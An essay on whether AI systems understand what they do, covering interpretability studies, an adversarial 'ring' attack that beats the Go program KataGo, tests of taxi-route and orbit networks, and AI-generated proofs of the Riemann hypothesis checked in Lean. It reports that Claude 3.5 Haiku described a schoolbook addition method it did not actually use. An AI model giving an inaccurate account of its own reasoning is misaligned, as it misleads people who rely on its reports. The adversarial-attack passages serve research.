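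Beckmann and Queloz think the finished circuit functionally meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies thousands of separate facts under one principle. But a pocket calculator also applies a general procedure, so the calculator is as much a problem for them as for anyone who sides with EQUATION. They could reply that the network found its own rule, but that would add a requirement about causal history to an account of internal structure. It seems more consistent to accept that the network and the calculator both understand something very narrow. This network can't add modulo 97, and nobody has found anything in it that represents why rotation gives the right answers.

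### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding explains why the circuit is better than the memorised answers. Roughly, he holds that one person understands something better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Chen and colleagues classify this account as a hybrid because it requires both an internal representation and the ability to use it.

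Both requirements are necessary. The axioms of arithmetic fit on an index card and a huge number of theorems follow from them, but someone who memorises the axioms and can't derive anything from them doesn't understand arithmetic. Block's table has the opposite problem, because it gives useful replies only by storing an astronomical number of them. Wilkenfeld's account therefore gives a reason other than intuition to deny that the table understands.

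Whether the modular addition network is more compressed than a table of answers depends on how we measure length. The network has more than 200,000 weights, while a complete table has 12,769 entries, so by a simple count the table is shorter. The network is more compressed only if we measure the shortest description of what its weights do. DeMoss and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz cite, used measures of this kind and found that a network's complexity falls when it groks. But the length of a description also depends on what the describer already knows, since "add the angles" is a short description only for someone who knows about angles.

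### Structure that does no work

The most direct objection to a model-based account is that a system might contain the right structure without using it properly, like a student who has Newton's law in their brain but keeps misapplying it. Interventions were supposed to answer this objection, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a feature can pass an intervention test even though the network doesn't use it.

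Suppose a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and one direction in its internal activity controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A researcher testing whether gender controls the verb might pick a direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb direction. Replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" along this combined direction also changes the activity along the verb direction, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The test suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, but we know it doesn't, because we added the neuron ourselves.

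Sutter and colleagues found similar false features in real pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used a common method that searches for directions that make the interventions succeed, and they conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. The Othello results seem less vulnerable to this problem because the probes were trained only to report the board, not to change the moves. Edits still produced the right set of legal moves, even on boards the network could never have encountered. The modular addition result is safer still, because the researchers traced the computation through the weights, but few findings about large models are this well supported.

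### From small networks to frontier models

Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, and the modular addition network did a single task. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder problems. Even a small network can give untidy results. Chen and colleagues mention one that learned from taxi routes and predicted them well, although its internal map contained impossible streets.

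There is some evidence that larger, commercial models also contain general procedures. Researchers at Anthropic have traced circuits in the company's Claude 3.5 models for planning a poem, making a medical diagnosis and refusing unsafe requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how close it is to the end of a line by rotating an internal representation of the character count, much as the small network rotates numbers. But these traces cover particular prompts, and the models are much older than those that produced the proofs of 2026.

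*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. One known problem it lists with sparse autoencoders is that features change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If two runs on the same model find different features, at least some of those features may reflect the method more than the model.

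Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a network acquires in training and then keeps, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. The modular addition circuit is an example of crystallised understanding, because it stays fixed once training ends. On a model-based account, puzzle scores alone can't establish whether language models also have fluid understanding. Solving puzzles with unfamiliar rules would show that a system can work out the rules, but not what happens inside it when it does.

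More fundamentally, researchers can recognise only structures they already know. Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that people could decode the modular addition network only because they knew Fourier analysis and recognised it in the weights. If a frontier model found a proof using concepts that no mathematician has, its circuits might look like noise. On a model-based account, such a model could understand its theorem very well without anyone being able to tell. Failing to find understanding inside a large model is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

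### Many mechanisms at once

Language models often use several different mechanisms for one task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that compute the sum's last digit, 5. This gives the right answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5, but it differs from the single procedure children learn at school.

The small networks can also use more than one method at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks can learn modular addition by different algorithms, including one they named "pizza", and that one network can run several in parallel. Late in a game, the Othello network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board, which suggests that it has a shortcut for nearly full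 boards. Yet editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves in those positions, so Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg think that it runs both methods.

Beckmann and Queloz call the mechanisms inside a model a "motley mix" and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and whose experts can be outvoted. In one case they describe, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content sometimes overwhelm it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument when the conclusion is implausible, such as that some apples are institutions.

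People make similar mistakes and also use estimates and shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They conclude that the motley mix needn't stop us from crediting a model with understanding, but that it weakens our reasons to trust the model. We can't tell from even a long record of correct answers whether a principle or a collection of shortcuts produced them, and shortcuts are more likely to fail on an unfamiliar problem.

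There is some evidence that the good and bad mechanisms can be separated. In work that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. A model that works with a proof checker also gets some of the correction that Beckmann and Queloz find missing, because the checker rejects a bad step whichever mechanism produced it.

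## Tests of whether expert performance comes with understanding

Ability-based and model-based accounts agree that a system that understands something should cope with cases unlike the ones it learned from. An exam with new questions, for example, usually separates students who understand the subject from those who memorised last year's answers. Researchers have tested several AI systems that looked expert on unfamiliar cases. Most of the early experiments used small networks built for one task, and the language models in them are now old.

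### Go programs and the ring

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. By 2022 the program KataGo was far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move.

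Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo reacts too late and loses the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Nobody can play Go perfectly, so Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weak spots. A human champion might also lose to someone who had practised for months against a frozen copy of them, but after losing one ring-shaped group, the champion would watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's network doesn't change between games. The mistake is also elementary, since beginners soon learn to check whether a surrounded group can escape, and the rule is the same for every shape. KataGo seems to have learned which groups are safe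 in common shapes without learning the general rule.

KataGo's developer tried to fix KataGo's weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, but another attacker used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version. The lower win rate suggests that the extra training helped. Still, a person who understood why the first ring was captured wouldn't need separate training on oblong ones.

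### The taxi network's map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". The networks received no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

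The researchers then tested whether the networks recognised when two routes led to the same place. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, any continuation open to one is open to the other. The network trained on random routes followed this rule only half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes only 10% of the time. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, which contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors didn't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

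Detours also made the networks less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the network rated lowest, the shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-route network did much better, but only 51% of its journeys were valid when 75% of turns were replaced.

For two years this was a standard example of expert performance without an accurate internal model. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route network's internal activity and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position mid-ride, changing it to a corner one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn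 was the one that would reach the destination from that corner. When they used a random intersection for the edit, this happened only 8% of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network has the map but sometimes misidentifies its position, which is why its route directions implied such a strange map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger. The network then produces a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. The signal for the true position becomes much weaker on journeys that were very rare in training, in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. When the researchers continually strengthened this signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

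The position edits are fairly convincing evidence that the network uses its map. The parasite-feature problem matters less here, because the researchers took each intersection's direction from the network's average activity there and didn't search for directions that made the edits succeed. But the map doesn't account for everything, since strengthening the position signal raised success on the detour test only from 63% to 72%. In the new examination, only 12.7% of the shortest-route network's intersections were readable to the same standard, so the original conclusion still looks right for that network.

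On a model-based account, the random-route network understands the layout of Manhattan fairly well. On an ability-based account, whether it does depends on how much weight one gives to long detours. We would still say that a driver who knew the streets very well knew something about Manhattan, even if she got lost after sixty turns.

### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law.

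They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit). They then gave the network a little further training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned Newton's law, this should have been easy, because the law is short:

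F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force F grows with the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them. But the network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network relied on piecemeal rules that didn't carry over to a new task.

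However, the network didn't need Newton's law for the task it was trained on. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet moved in an ellipse, and Kepler's rules were enough to predict its position. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the deeper law, but the result would have counted more heavily against the network if its training had required that law.

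In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this very accurately, which made a law about distance hard to find. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added some noise during training to make the network more robust. When the new network could use the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), in line with Kepler's description of orbits. When it could use only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly instead (about 0.999).

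The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so ranking by test score would have put Kepler above Newton, much as Dr Benchmark ranked LOOK-UP above EQUATION. But the result is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the researchers built part of the answer into the network's design by restricting it to two positions. Newton's laws make a planet's next position depend only on its latest position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to work out both. The researchers also only probed the network for force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network could apply what it had learned to a new task.

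Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their test on three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of their answers were poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models also had to recognise that the law applied.

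### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls it potemkin understanding when a model can state a rule but not use it. The name comes from the sham villages that supposedly had fronts but no houses. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

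They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. If a model can answer the exam questions correctly and still misuse the concept, its score is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's.

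"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the published failure rates were 55% for classifying examples and 40% for both producing and editing them.

Those rates overstate how many answers were wrong. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, and the researchers rescaled the results so that guessing counts as a 100% failure rate. A rate of 55% therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. A table in the LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* gives overall rates of 28%, 20% and 20%, so the researchers seem to have doubled the other two rates as well.

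Another objection in the post is that the study had no human comparison group. That is a serious omission, since teachers regularly meet students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and the post's author also doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. This is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for psychological biases, which had to be spotted in posts from a Reddit forum, with expert opinion determining the right answer. Rhymes are also an awkward test because a model receives chunks of text and never hears the words.

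The results of a second experiment are harder to explain away. The researchers asked models for an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. Even a person with the wrong idea of a haiku would accept the haikus they wrote. But o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, so this kind of incoherence isn't a fixed feature of language models.

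Newer models still show a related gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93–96% at judging on one kind of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 26 percentage points lower at listing, and Claude scored 8 points lower. Both also had a large gap on programming problems. In another condition, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67% to 98% and its gap almost disappeared. The paper didn't repeat the Potemkin test, and people also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to think of all of them. But the results suggest that some of these gaps depend on how a model is run as well as on what it has learned.

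### A model's account of its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

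People's accounts of their own thinking can be just as wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right over the far left by almost four to one. They said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

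A 1998 study of arithmetic is an even closer match. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which one can answer without calculating. Most of the children began answering too quickly to have done the sums, while still saying they had added and then subtracted. They seem to have understood that adding 5 and taking it away again changes nothing, even though they couldn't yet say so.

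The mismatch shows that a model's account of its own processing is unreliable, but not that the model doesn't understand addition. Its answer was a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, and was wrong only about what had happened inside the network. Mathematicians do something similar when they reach a result by a hunch and publish a tidy proof. But people report fairly well on steps they take deliberately, such as carrying a 1 on paper, and we know roughly which of their reports to trust. We have much less experience of when to trust a model's reports.

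### Unfamiliar games and real work

Another way to test a system's understanding is to give it kinds of problems it hasn't encountered before. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives a person or a model small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

If understanding is an ability, a high score on such a test would be strong evidence of it, because a model that has to find out what each game requires can't pass by reciting text. The evidence would be weaker if developers had prepared the model for similar games, which they can do once a test is public. We would also be less impressed by a person's high score if they had practised on similar games.

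A player can tell from the game whether a move worked, but a researcher has no such feedback and must judge which result is important. That requires seeing how the results bear on the question, which is close to what philosophers mean by understanding.

A model could do well at unfamiliar games and still miss the main finding of a study. It could also settle for its first attempt at a research problem, but that might be carelessness more than a lack of understanding, and capable people do it too.

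### Absent, patchy or unlike ours

These failures are poor evidence that AI systems understand nothing. If understanding required flawless performance, people wouldn't qualify either. The taxi network had a map, even though it failed its tests badly enough to convince most readers that it didn't. The orbit network is the best example of a real gap, because it lacked Newton's law, but it could still have had a good grasp of the shapes of orbits.

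Patchy understanding fits the results much better. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains but don't understand as people do. It finds that they lack, among other things, lasting learning from experience, which KataGo would need to avoid losing the same way twice.

Human understanding is patchy too, but its gaps are in familiar places. Someone who beats Go professionals will notice that a large group is about to die, and someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually complete a verse. AI systems have broken both expectations. The most reasonable conclusion is that their understanding is patchy, with gaps in different places from ours. It is harder to say whether it is also a different kind of understanding. Some of the strangest gaps, such as GPT-4o's disagreements with itself,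 were much smaller in models trained to reason, and a deep difference in kind should be harder to train away. But the ring attack still worked after two rounds of retraining, which is evidence for such a difference.

We can't extrapolate from a model's successes as we would from a person's. If a graduate student proves a hard theorem, we can safely assume that she knows which of its assumptions she used, but someone should ask a model which ones it used. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim about understanding until it matches the evidence.

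## Proofs that computers have checked and no person has followed

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They listed nearly 2,000 small patterns of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there was one, would have to contain a pattern from the list. For each pattern, they then showed that a map containing it couldn't be the smallest to need five colours, because an even smaller one would need five too. So no map needs five colours. A computer did the pattern-by-pattern part, which took more than a thousand hours, and mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof that nobody could read in full.

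The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In his view, proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole argument and confirm each step. Nobody could do that with the computer's calculations, so believing the theorem meant trusting a machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. Teller seems to be right, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone can read all of it.

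People also aren't especially reliable at checking long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture that no way of stacking equal balls fills more than about 74% of the space, the share filled by a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on his 300 pages and the accompanying programs, and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he and his colleagues spent over a decade turning the proof into code that proof checkers could test, and finished in 2014.

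In a more recent case, Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The mathematician Ravi Vakil released the draft on 20 November 2026, a year earlier than planned. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo himself had said the draft wasn't ready to share. Still, people could read the proof, and an expert had spent months doing so.

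Computer checking is now better evidence than human reading that a long proof is correct. Proof checkers have largely resolved Tymoczko's worry, which was about certainty. They don't supply an explanation where a proof lacks one, but that was never a serious problem for the four colour theorem, because Appel and Haken understood their strategy and left only the routine cases to the machine.

### Four results from 2026

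People can follow some of the AI results of 2026 much better than others. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers, so people could soon study it like any other proof.

In July Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude had generated, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can reverse the map. Claude's counterexample is a map in three dimensions. A person can quickly check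 it by hand by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so nothing could reverse it. This check doesn't explain how anyone would think of the map.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) noted the next day that the company had put its results fully into Lean. There was also a written proof, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written and Lean proofs contain different arguments.

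The theorem still stands, because Lean accepted a proof of it. But Lean didn't check the written argument, which is the part people can learn from. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers didn't match how it actually added them. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose into Lean faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding for any program whether it will ever stop), which no program can solve. Their real examples are more worrying than this result, which concerns every possible text and so doesn't tell us how often translations go wrong in practice.

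The Riemann proof has no written argument to compare with the computer-checked version. The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes up to a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the size of such errors depends on where a function called zeta equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. His hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. If so, the errors are about as small as they can be, and the error at a million is no more than about 550.

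On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code. The organisation behind Lean and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the Riemann proof the next day.

Length alone doesn't explain why nobody has followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. No one will read all of those lines either, but mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. They had no such proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the code was written.

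### What the checks established

Eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. In Torres's summary, the first is whether the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians wrote in ordinary language. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it takes advantage of a bug in the kernel. Computers can check the last three, but a person has to check the first.

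People had done this part in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. In words, the statement is that if zeta equals zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Writing such a statement takes care. It excludes 1, for example, because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something everywhere, so the library supplies a filler value. Because this statement existed before the proof did, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

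Someone could still have tampered with the definitions behind the theorem. If you redefined zeta so that it equalled 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, and you could prove the hypothesis in a line or two. A program called comparator guards against this by checking that the proved theorem and its definitions match Mathlib's. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes other checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

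Several kernels could still share a bug. Two of the checkers the Lean community used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The community also ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

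These checks make the Riemann proof one of the most thoroughly tested in mathematics. A person could run all of them without knowing what a prime number is. They are also easy to skip, and when Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet run the last two on many of the several hundred results OpenAI had released in October.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. It uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, even counting repeats. If you can build such a polynomial with a zero that repeats 10 times at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 10 solutions, because each one accounts for 10 of the 100 zeros. Making the zeros repeat more often, without raising the degree, lowers this limit.

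Mathematicians use calculus to detect repeated zeros, but nobody knows how to do the kind of calculus this requires on whole numbers. Alpöge's note, long parts of which appear in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a substitute. He had noticed two quite different ideas used in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work towards a setting where the same combination might succeed. That setting uses automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. An operation called a theta lift turns one such function into another, and each lift in a chain partly substitutes for a repeated zero.

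For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the finished argument as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. A simple example with whole numbers is that a nonzero number divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024.

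Alpöge therefore chose the approach, but near the end he was directing work that he couldn't assess himself. He admitted he had not fully mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He based his account of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt. Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison fits his choice of approach better than the end of the work because, unlike a jockey, who can see the finishing line, he needed Lean to check that the proof was complete.

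It is hard to say how much his direction mattered. Someone at Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't find a proof, though Anthropic reports that the attempt led to a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Success came after months of work with an expert, but the successful model may also have been better than the earlier one. The only detailed account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that made the model.

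### Making the proof shorter

Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but three days later he said this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true figure as about 60,000, but Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still repeated the larger one in December. Alpöge also said most of the material was probably unnecessary.

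The first people who tried to shorten the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The rest was supporting theory, much of it established mathematics not yet in Mathlib. Tools that delete unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two completely rewritten versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and includes notes to guide a human reader. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the compact version through the checkers, which confirmed that it proves the same five theorems.

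The version of the proof written for people is four times as long as the compact one. A proof can be short because it leaves out what would help someone follow it, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) rightly warns that shortening the code doesn't make the argument easy to understand.

Other people are trying to put the proof into ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two simpler estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Two longer accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work on them and no independent person has reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz. As happened with Navier–Stokes,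 a readable account could easily describe a different argument from the one in the code, and Lean can't detect that because it doesn't check prose.

### Five stages

In August, three months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

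1. Someone, or some system, generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. Mathematicians digest it, which means that they referee it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory of its field. Textbooks give its most natural form, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof".

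These stages used to go together, so mathematicians could reward the first and expect the rest to follow. AI has sped up the first two far more than the others. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up at each stage faster than people can deal with them. The Riemann proof passed the second stage in a day and is now in the third.

AI can also help with explanation, but Tao thinks it can make a proof too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers learn from these signs where to slow down. A polished AI text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao also doubts that authors and their tools can speed up the fourth stage on their own, since it consists of other people accepting and using the result.

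Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a computer has verified it. This is a sensible rule for journals but less convincing as a claim about proofs, because the Riemann code has everything a proof needs to establish its theorem. Alpöge wouldn't yet pass Tao's test, though he has said he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*.

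### What a proof is for

Tao bases his rule on a view he quotes from a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". In 2019 the number theorist Michael Harris applied a similar view to proof checkers. He argued that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gained little from formal verification, because mathematicians treat the proof as the start of a continuing conversation rather than a finished object. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University made the same complaint about the Riemann proof, saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

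The opposing view is that a truth is worth having however one comes by it. Many theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, and those that need only what Alpöge and Claude proved became unconditional overnight. For instance, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but he could guarantee that it always gave the right answer only by assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis. The guarantee now holds without that assumption, and nobody had to understand the proof to get it. (A fast test with no such assumption has existed since 2002, but it is slower in practice.)

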